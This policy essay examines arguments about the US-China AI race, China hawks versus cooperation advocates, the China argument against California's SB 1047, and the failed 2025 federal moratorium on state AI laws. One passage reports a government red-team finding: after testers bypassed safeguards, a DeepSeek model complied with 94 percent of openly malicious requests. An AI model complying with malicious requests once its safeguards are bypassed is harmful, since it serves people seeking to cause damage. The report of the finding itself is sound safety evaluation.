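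They decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think this situation is unrealistic and point out that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. Hawks may find this evasive because it leaves open the case that worries them most.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence as a response to a rival that does begin to race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that each state threaten to sabotage, or as a last resort attack, any project that comes close to superintelligence. This might delay such projects for a while. But better algorithms would eventually let developers manage without the giant data centres that make easy targets, and a missile strike on one could start a nuclear war.

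Washington can also protect American labs from theft, monitor Chinese data centres and enforce its chip controls without declaring that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world.

### A lead buys time for safety

Some hawks fear an AI catastrophe as much as their critics do. They want the United States to be far enough ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead.

Amodei first presented this idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, expand quickly and deny its adversaries chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to become militarily superior, while sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the adversaries would become isolated until it was in their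 interest to accept the same bargain and stop competing. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracy's apparent victory at the collapse of the Soviet Union would last.

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei explained how a US lead would help with safety. If the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry about dangerous Chinese systems and Chinese domination at the same time. Amodei prefers gaining the lead through export controls to gaining it by going faster, because going faster uses up the time that the lead is meant to provide. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

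Export controls matter so much to Amodei because he expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he predicted that such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that access to chips would determine whether China had it too. Even if the two countries had equal AI, he thought China could devote more of its talent and money to military uses. He had recently written an article on chips with Matt Pottinger, a China specialist who was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They judged Huawei's best chips "substantially less capable" than Nvidia's and thought China was struggling to meet its own demand for chips.

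Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it could pause for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to safety research. With a lead of only two months, he thinks, it would almost certainly rush towards superintelligence without any margin for safety. Under his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs if China accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

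Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. If those habits persist, it matters a good deal which country's companies develop the most dangerous abilities first.

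### Would the United States spend the lead?

A lead makes AI safer only if the country that holds it is willing to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith to explain why racing makes countries less willing to do so. In the model, AI development is safe as long as developers know how to handle the most capable system. Safety research widens the range of systems they can handle, while other research makes systems more capable. Developers test how close the most capable system is to the limit of that range, and they have to stop when the tests show that the next system will exceed it.

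Carlsmith calls the ability to stop "capability restraint". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that competitive pressure weakens it, and that much safety research then loses its value, because testing for dangerous abilities is of little use if nobody will act on the results. Speed also does damage, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

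This is reasoning about pressures rather than a study of how leaders behave, and a hawk can answer that a country two years ahead is under much less pressure than one level with its rival. But events in Washington are not encouraging. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even the chip controls and modest regulation his company proposed. In September Trump dismissed warnings like the one in Amodei's essay on slowing down. Anthropic's own paper from May calls for tighter controls, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. None of these measures would make an American developer slow down, although Amodei's later proposals would.

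American companies also race each other. A developer that is six months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, so it could not slow down for long without risking being overtaken at home. Amodei's solution is a common legal framework for companies in the democracies. The strategy therefore needs domestic regulation, and the race with China is the standard argument against such regulation. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it was "absolutely correct" to argue that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies, and he wanted export controls to create enough room for such laws. But lawmakers who constantly hear that China is close behind are unlikely to believe that there is room to regulate.

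The hawks may be right that the US lead is small. In 2026, VandeHei put the best Chinese models about six months behind, so a six-month pause would use up that lead. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is still achievable, but only if Washington closes the gaps in its controls.

A bigger lead might not last, because a rival could steal the technology. On a five-level scale of computer security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three, while keeping out a determined and well-funded state requires level five. They also doubt that being one step ahead would let a country dominate a rival. If each generation of AI is only somewhat better than the last, a country at the thirtieth step might overpower one at the fifteenth but not one at the twenty-ninth.

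Trying to get that far ahead is dangerous, because a state that expects to be dominated permanently has a reason to attack while it still can. Aschenbrenner admits that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", at least initially, and he proposes his deal partly to prevent a desperate Chinese attack. But China would have to trust the promises of a country that, by his account, could by then destroy Chinese nuclear forces. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He reports that some of its supporters privately call it "crush China".

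Hawks can fairly reply that a tie would leave most of these dangers in place and make some worse. That is a good reason not to give away a lead, but a weaker reason to rush to extend one or to tell China that the purpose is to make it give up competing.

### Kahl's competition without a finish line

Kahl accepts most of what hawks say about the rivalry but rejects the idea that one country will win it. His 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor. The two countries lead in different areas. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, but Kahl told Chivvis that China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 35,000 in the United States.

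Kahl thinks the most likely result is an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity, in which American companies sell the most advanced AI services while China leads in using AI in machines and in spreading cheaper systems around the world. Washington would then have to compete for a long time while working with Beijing on the risks that both face. In the Carnegie conversation, Kahl recalls that Pottinger wants to contain China until its communist government collapses, as the Soviet one did. Kahl considers this policy infeasible and probably reckless. He would settle for an America that remains secure, prosperous and in control of its own future.

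Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Yet in the same paper it describes 2026 as a possible "breakaway opportunity" and hopes to lock in a lead by 2028, which sounds like a race with a deadline. The tension arises because AI that helps build better AI might make a small lead permanent. In that case, there would be something like a finish line and Kahl's picture would be wrong. He is probably right if rivals keep copying each other and factories, robots and electricity matter as much as models.

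### What the hawks stand to gain

Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts when the essays came out, according to Lawfare. Course material from Aalborg University says the fund, Situational Awareness LP, later managed more than $1.5 billion. Such a fund presumably benefits if investors believe AI will soon transform the world. Still, someone who sincerely believed the forecasts would probably also invest based on them, and he calls in the essays for strict security and government involvement that many AI companies would find burdensome.

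The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei's support for chip controls is weak evidence of public spirit, because the controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That support did put him in open conflict with the administration, as when he called selling advanced chips to China "crazy" in a January 2026 Bloomberg interview. His opposition to the proposed moratorium on state AI laws is better evidence, because the moratorium would have freed his own company from those laws too. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he also names AI companies as a danger in their own right and says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny.

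These motives are not evidence about whether China will race. China claims Taiwan and wants to lead in AI, regardless of who profits from saying so. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check a claim, and hawks who run AI companies make two such claims, that AGI is near and that their country would use a lead to make AGI safe. The second is partly a promise about how their own companies will behave, and laws that held them to it would be more reliable than even sincere assurances.

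### What still divides hawks from cooperation advocates

Hawks such as Amodei and Kahl agree with cooperation advocates more than the argument over race talk suggests. Both groups accept that the two countries compete, and both think a close race to AGI would be the most dangerous kind. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that treaties might make things 10 percent safer, and said the world should "absolutely seize that 10%". He told people who want a pause that their first task was to find compelling evidence of danger, since only that might persuade two rival powers to stop. By September 2026 he was proposing coordination with Beijing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for their part, want inspections or other ways to verify an agreement, and penalties for breaking it, so that it does not rely on Chinese goodwill.

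The two sides still disagree about whether China would hold back from a race to AGI if the United States did so first and each could check on the other. In his writing up to January 2026, Amodei assumes that it would not, because the prize is too valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that American restraint would make Chinese restraint substantially more likely. Neither view has been tested directly, because the US government has not yet slowed its leading developers in a way that China could verify.

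## The China argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024

California's SB 1047 was the first American proposal to require safety tests on powerful AI models before their release, according to Transformer. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. A campaign website aimed at Californians carried the claim that the bill would help China, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Most of the bill's opponents relied on other objections, so the China argument may not explain the veto.

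### What the bill required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as some heavily modified versions of them. No publicly released model had reached 10²⁶ operations by July 2024, according to *Response to Inaccurate, Inflammatory Statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). This open letter was addressed to two of the bill's fiercest opponents, Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z).

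Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The developer would also have needed a way to shut down any copy it still held. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) adds that developers would have submitted their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

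These duties would have applied to any developer doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped them by moving its headquarters to Texas. A Chinese company that offered a large enough model in California would have had the same duties as an American one. Wiener called the bill a light touch because the big developers had already promised the White House that they would run safety tests.

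The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. Over the summer Wiener dropped a planned regulatory division and a perjury penalty for false safety certificates. Both houses approved the final version in late August with votes from both parties, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

### From a website to the letters

Marc Andreessen said that his AI policy talks in Washington changed once someone mentioned China (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). In an essay against AI safety regulation, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

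His firm paid for a website, stopsb1047.com. The site urged California residents to contact their Assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports.

The firm's chief legal officer was more restrained in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that Chinese companies in particular were "rapidly catching up to the most advanced American AI models", and that this made it the worst time to add new burdens. Its evidence was a New York Times article from the week before. The letter then listed seven main objections, including vagueness, criminal penalties and harm to start-ups, and none of them was about China.

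On page 10, the letter again mentioned China, as one of the places California might lose developers to. But the companies it cited, Apple, HP and Tesla, had moved their headquarters to other states, such as Texas and North Carolina, or built large new sites there. These examples are poor evidence that a testing requirement would send American AI developers to China, especially since the same sentence described China as a danger to national security.

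In OpenAI's letter of 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, mentioned China once, when he argued that a clear federal framework would "help the U.S. maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China" (OpenAI, 2024). This was an argument about who should write the rules, and it would be equally compatible with a federal law as strict as SB 1047. Kwon separately warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. The line about China was more prominent in press coverage than in the letter. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) put it near the top.

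Trade groups mostly wrote about foreign competition without naming China. The California Chamber of Commerce warned in its *Request for Veto* (2024), also signed by the National Venture Capital Association and the technology group TechNet, that the bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI". Two technology associations, SIIA and CTA, predicted in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security and drive users to "less safe foreign models". NetChoice (2024) and seven allied groups pointed instead to Europe, where they thought regulation had stifled the technology industry.

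In opposing SB 1047, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote about small businesses, open-source software and a patchwork of state rules. It did not mention foreign competition, though it had used the race with China to argue against a federal privacy bill two years earlier.

### Democrats in Congress and Meta

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, argued in a letter to Wiener on 7 August that the science of testing AI was too immature to support legal duties (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected discrimination and deepfakes. She feared for "U.S. competitiveness in AI" but did not mention China.

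On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described the request as rare. In a passage that NetChoice quoted, they objected that developers cannot completely control what people do with their products. KQED reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

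The American Prospect noted that the Democrats' letter echoed industry lobbyists' arguments. It also reported that Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team and that Pelosi's household held at least $16 million in shares and options in four large technology companies. These connections raise fair questions about the two politicians' motives, but they do not suggest that fear of China influenced either of them much.

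Meta complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and placed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

The letters from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Lofgren, the two chambers of commerce, NetChoice's coalition, and SIIA and CTA cover most of the organised opposition. Only the Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI letters mention China, and neither makes it a main objection. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) listed the opponents' arguments and put China last. Wiener's July letter rebutted claims about prison, start-ups, open-source software and companies leaving the state, but did not mention China. Opponents seem to have used the warning about China mainly as a slogan for the public.

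The letters do not cover private lobbying. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. China may have come up more often in private conversations than in the letters.

### How the other objections held up

Some attacks on the bill were false. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explained that a person commits perjury in California only if they state something they know to be untrue.

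The warning about start-ups was also weak, at least for the bill's first few years, because few start-ups spend $100 million to train a single model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several companies it funded had raised more than that, but raising that much is different from spending it on one training run. The firm also counted at least three existing models above the bill's threshold, but it used the bill's lower figure for modifying a large model, 3 × 10²⁵ operations, instead of the 10²⁶ required for training a new one. Its argument was stronger for later years, because the bill would have let a state agency change the computing threshold after 2026.

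The objection about open-weight models was more serious. Anyone can download such a model, change it and run it without the developer's help. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes the fear that liability would discourage Meta from publishing its models, which many start-ups used because they could not afford to train their own. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), who supported the bill's aims, shared the concern about open-source developers. Wiener amended the bill to end the shutdown duty once a model left its developer's possession, but Lofgren still expected developers to stop releasing models if they could be liable for what others did with them.

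This objection also supports a better China argument than the one on the website. If American developers had stopped publishing their models, start-ups might have built on Chinese ones instead. Many developers turned to Chinese models over the next two years anyway. SB 1047 cannot have caused that change, because it never took effect, but it might have sped up the change if it had.

The bill's prominent supporters included two former senior defense officials: Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, according to a summary of *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). Elon Musk also supported it, though his own AI company was competing to build the largest models.

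### Who should write the rules

OpenAI, Lofgren and the US Chamber all wanted the federal government to take the lead. Their case is reasonable because federal agencies know far more than a state government about biological weapons and foreign threats, and one national standard is easier to follow than fifty. Supporters of the bill mostly replied that Congress would not act. Writing for Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, Gandhi said in *Setting the Record Straight* that he found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state.

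Wiener went further and blamed the companies for the gridlock. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* recalls an August 2024 interview in which he said businesses that tell states to leave a problem to the federal government were often "the same corporate actors that are making it impossible for Congress". His example was net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. California passed its own law in 2018 after telephone and cable companies defeated a federal effort. He also pointed out that California enacted a privacy law that year despite warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and that Congress had still not passed a national one six years later.

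Wiener's examples came from older fights, so they did not prove that AI companies were doing the same. OpenAI supported three federal bills, but by its own description they would have backed a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. None of these measures would have required developers to test their models. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state laws in favour of a "purely voluntary" national framework, which fits Wiener's description much better.

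OpenAI also cited President Biden's executive order as evidence that Washington was already acting. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety supported SB 1047, had warned that such an order was "rescindable by some future administration". Trump revoked Biden's order five months after OpenAI's letter.

After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the bill's Democratic critics to lead on a national AI policy, according to MacKenzie in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. It asked them to begin with parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, such as whistleblower protection. Two years later, Congress was still divided over AI regulation.

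### Newsom's reasons

The veto message, Newsom (2024), does not mention China or any other foreign competitor. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally dangerous.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating risks to national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing. He therefore rejected OpenAI's central argument, which the company had tied to competition with China.

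Newsom's reasons were closer to other objections in the opponents' letters. Three weeks earlier, the California Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill continued to "fixate on computing power and cost rather than capability". Lofgren had criticised "requirements without a sound evidentiary basis", and Newsom asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The overlap shows which arguments he was willing to defend in public, but these criticisms were common, so it does not prove that either letter persuaded him.

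Newsom may have left his real reasons out of the veto message. He was clearly worried about competitiveness, since he boasted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against curtailing innovation. Months earlier, at a symposium in Berkeley, he had said that overregulation could put the state "in a perilous position". But he had reason to worry about losing jobs and tax revenue to Texas whether or not China was competing.

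The website's campaign directed the China warning at members of the Assembly, who passed the bill anyway. The warning may still have helped make the bill controversial enough to veto. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by a supporter of the bill, says Andreessen Horowitz's campaign got most of the attention on Twitter, but the firm was only one of several major opponents and perhaps not the most influential.

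### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum predicted that other states would copy the bill or try something similar, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with strong bipartisan support in June 2025. The act required developers of powerful models to test them and assess their risks. In California, Wiener wrote a lighter bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and required the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. It left out SB 1047's liability for harm and its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

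DeepSeek's R1 model now gave opponents better evidence for the China argument. In April 2025 Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said "we must win" the race with China. He urged American companies to pursue growth instead of holding back over possible harmful uses, according to Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025).

In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that its aims included opposing policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". That argument could apply to almost any state safety law, and in November the super PAC used it against the RAISE Act. It chose the act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, Alex Bores, as its first electoral target and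 said that state laws like his would help China win.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The China argument failed to stop either bill, even though Chinese competition looked much stronger that year than it had in 2024. The comparison with SB 1047 is imperfect because SB 53 required less of developers and had Anthropic's support. It was also harder to argue that California and New York should wait for the federal government once Biden's executive order was gone. The companies won concessions from Hochul, but those changes bring New York's rules into line with California's, so they look more like a response to complaints about a patchwork of state laws than to fears about China.

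## The attempts to block state AI laws from Washington, 2025 to 2026

By mid-March 2025, state legislators had proposed 781 AI bills that year, according to a count OpenAI cited. Fighting each one separately, as the industry had fought SB 1047, would have been slow and expensive, so several companies asked Washington to block state AI laws wholesale. Obsolete traces the idea to Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024 on the blog of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with some funding from Google and Amazon. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force on AI raised the idea of preempting state laws while setting a strong federal standard.

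### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House science office invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 8,700, according to TechTarget. Fortune (2025) noted "frequent invocations of China" in OpenAI's submission. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and that the American lead was narrowing. He proposed that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should get relief from state rules on the security of frontier (most advanced) models. His example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. He wrote that this arrangement would neutralise the "potential PRC benefit" (People's Republic of China) from burdensome state laws.

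Lehane reasoned that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This is true of an open-weight model like DeepSeek's, which people can use without dealing with the company. But a federal safety rule would be just as hard to enforce in China. His reasoning is therefore an argument against binding rules at any level of government, not just state laws, and it suits the voluntary federal framework that OpenAI wanted instead. Lehane conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override the state laws.

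Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) also asked for a federal law to override state restrictions on developing models. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, warned that if start-ups could not compete, the United States risked surrendering its lead to other countries, "particularly China". The proposal would have left states free to police harmful conduct within their borders. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, also from a16z, argued that when developers spend heavily on complying with different state laws, their products get worse and users turn to products from countries such as China and Russia. It cited DeepSeek as proof that this was already happening. Yet DeepSeek had succeeded when American developers faced hardly any state rules on how to build models, so its success cannot show how much harm such rules do.

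Other requests relied less on China. Google wanted Washington to preempt a "chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Meta asked for preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda", and complained that fragmented rules would raise its costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. TechNet, a trade group, asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, to last until there were national standards, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Amazon worried about a patchwork but did not ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption, although Anthropic was a member of TechNet.

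Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before it was widely known. The companies' alarm may have been sincere, but their requests had not changed.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to Trump's "big, beautiful" tax and spending bill. It would bar states and cities for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a “terrible idea”*). *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the clause surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments. The House passed the bill by a single vote.

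The House clause went well beyond most of the requests in March. TechNet had asked for a pause limited to frontier models. The clause would probably have blocked more than 200 existing state laws, by the count of the consumer group Public Citizen. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, warned that it would nullify laws against automated scam calls, deceptive deepfakes, explicit material made with AI and rent-setting software that discriminates. The clause also put no federal rules in place of the state ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force and promoted the moratorium, had told a conference in February that "we can't preempt something with nothing". According to Obsolete, Congress had never really preempted state laws without replacing them, though the airline deregulation of 1978 came close.

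Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But under the Byrd Rule, every provision in such a bill has to affect the federal budget. A ban on enforcing state laws seemed to be a policy change rather than a budget measure, and even some Republicans expected the Senate parliamentarian, who applies the rule, to throw it out.

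Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, got around this by tying the moratorium to money. His version added $500 million to a federal programme that pays for broadband in areas with poor internet access. States that took any of the new money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and would have put at risk their entire share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion. Divided evenly among the fifty states, the new money would have come to $10 million each and the existing money to $850 million.

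The parliamentarian approved this arrangement, which astonished lobbyists who opposed the moratorium. She then reopened her decision, and Republicans rewrote the text to clarify that a state that refused the new money would keep the old money. Cruz's committee stressed that the pause was voluntary, but its factsheet did not mention the $42.5 billion. The offer would have tempted rural, mostly Republican states more than the states whose laws worried the industry. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from the programme, but the money equalled 22 percent of Montana's budget and 0.3 percent of New York's.

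In the last days before the vote, Republican leaders shortened the moratorium to five years, probably to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. They also tried to exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. But an exempted law still could not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and Obsolete judged that the changes would not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

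### The China argument and the "patchwork" argument

Cruz made competition with China his most prominent argument. The Senate Commerce Committee factsheet issued under him, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, opened with the claim that the country leading in AI would shape the global order, and warned that America risked ceding its dominance to China unless Congress acted quickly. According to Poynter (2025), Cruz said on CNBC on 5 June that a 50-state patchwork of laws would drive AI development abroad and "cause America to lose the AI race to China". It is doubtful that state laws would drive development abroad because, as with SB 1047, a developer that moved away would generally still have to obey the rules of any state where it did business.

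Trump's officials also talked about the race. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the ban essential to "stay ahead of our adversaries", and David Sacks said light federal rules would "help rather than hobble the U.S. in winning the AI race". Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) quotes both men but also reports that the White House science office denied taking part in discussions of the bill.

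Chip Pickering, a former Republican congressman, lobbied for the moratorium as head of INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. He called it the right policy for American leadership and "equally important in the race against China", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. The day before the Senate vote, in INCOMPAS's *Cruz AI Framework* (2025), he cited the race in arguing that no single state should set the rules: "This is not California's race against China." Microsoft and Amazon were now supporting preemption through INCOMPAS, though neither had asked for it in March.

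The American Edge Project, which Meta has funded with tens of millions of dollars, made the argument on television. Axios' *New ad on the AI race* (2025) reported on 8 May that the group was spending a seven-figure sum on a commercial that began "America is in a race with China" and warned of Chinese censorship, oppression and control. The lines Axios published were about the race in general, not state laws. American Edge also told Punchbowl News that it was spending a seven-figure sum on cable and digital advertising to support the moratorium, apparently as a separate campaign. Its advertisements at the time showed American manufacturers using AI. One manufacturer said, "we can't let China get the upper hand."

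American Edge had used this approach before the moratorium existed. *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reports that when Transformer asked about the group's Facebook advertisements against AI regulation, its chief executive, Doug Kelly, answered by citing China's "$1.4 trillion dollar plan" to replace the United States as the technology leader.

Businesses talked more about the patchwork of state laws. Fred Humphries, who ran Microsoft's government affairs, warned of 50 states with "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". The US Chamber of Commerce wanted to stop "confusing" state and local rules. Sam Altman said on a podcast that a patchwork "would probably be a real mess".

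A press release from Cruz's office gives a rough idea of the balance between warnings about China and complaints about a patchwork of state laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* opens with the claim that the moratorium would help the United States "beat China in the AI race", then quotes 11 supporters, mostly trade associations and conservative groups. Five complain of a patchwork. Only one, a group that represents start-ups, mentions China, and it also complains of a patchwork. Several others say that the moratorium would keep America competitive or protect its global leadership, without naming a rival. Cruz's staff chose these statements and had no reason to leave out warnings about China, which would have matched their introduction.

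The patchwork of state laws seems to have mattered more to the businesses, while China gave politicians and advertisers a more stirring reason to support them. The patchwork was also the better argument, though its supporters exaggerated it. Lovely asked them for examples of state AI laws that a company could not obey without breaking another. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, replied that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI. Those definitions are inconsistent, but that doesn't mean the laws contradict one another. One apparent conflict was between a Colorado law that makes companies keep hiring data and a Californian right to have personal data deleted, but California's law has an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. Lovely writes that companies usually follow the strictest rules that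 apply to them. Still, checking fifty sets of definitions costs money, which is a greater burden for a start-up with one lawyer than for Google.

The patchwork argument supports a single national standard, strict or lenient, so it could not justify this moratorium, which contained no standard. Supporters said Congress would write one during the pause, but nothing obliged it to. The China argument supplied a justification, because if speed matters most, having no rules may be better than having a single national set.

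Lovely objects that China regulates AI much more strictly than the United States does and has been catching up anyway. That June, for example, Chinese chatbots switched off image recognition during the national university entrance exams. The example undermines the assumption that China leaves its developers alone. It does not prove that safety tests would be a light burden, because a developer loses very little by switching off one feature for a few days.

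### Why Hawley, Blackburn and Greene said no

Most of the Republicans who opposed the moratorium did not dispute that China was a rival. They had other objections, which the China argument did not address.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a nationalist conservative who distrusts the big technology companies, was among the Republicans who thought the moratorium gave those companies special treatment. Telling him that Meta and Google needed relief to beat China was unlikely to win his support, because he doubted that helping those companies would help the country.

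Blackburn was defending a law that Tennessee, home of the country music industry, had recently passed to protect musicians and artists from unauthorised use of their work and voices by AI. "We cannot prohibit states across the country from protecting Americans", she said. It is hard to see how suspending that law, or state laws on deepfakes and automated phone scams, would have hindered China, since such laws have little to do with how fast an American laboratory can build its next model. The moratorium's breadth therefore weakened the China argument. Keeping to TechNet's narrower request would at least have limited the suspension to laws that could plausibly affect the race.

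Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, the loudest critic in the House, objected to taking away the states' right to make their own laws. She wrote that she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, by "destroying federalism for 10 years". Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also defended his state's power to regulate and pointed to AI child safety laws he had signed. The House Freedom Caucus and the lobbying arm of the Heritage Foundation, both firmly on the right, opposed the provision too.

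*AI Regulation and Federalism*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, defends state laws on more practical grounds. Schools, employers and housing agencies use AI in particular communities, where local officials are often the first to hear complaints and notice a pattern of harm. A senator could accept that argument and still want strict export controls on China.

Dario Amodei, the China hawk with the most to gain from a moratorium, also opposed it. He wrote in the New York Times that it was "far too blunt an instrument" and that, without a federal plan, it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

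There was less opposition than the lopsided vote suggests. Obsolete and Bloomberg Government together named only six Republican senators with doubts. More than forty other Republicans also voted for removal, probably because they saw that the provision would fail and did not want to be on record defending it. Attaching the provision to Trump's tax bill also hurt the industry. Prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had helped defeat SB 1047, but no Democrat wanted to rescue part of a Trump bill. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the companies had not fully anticipated this.

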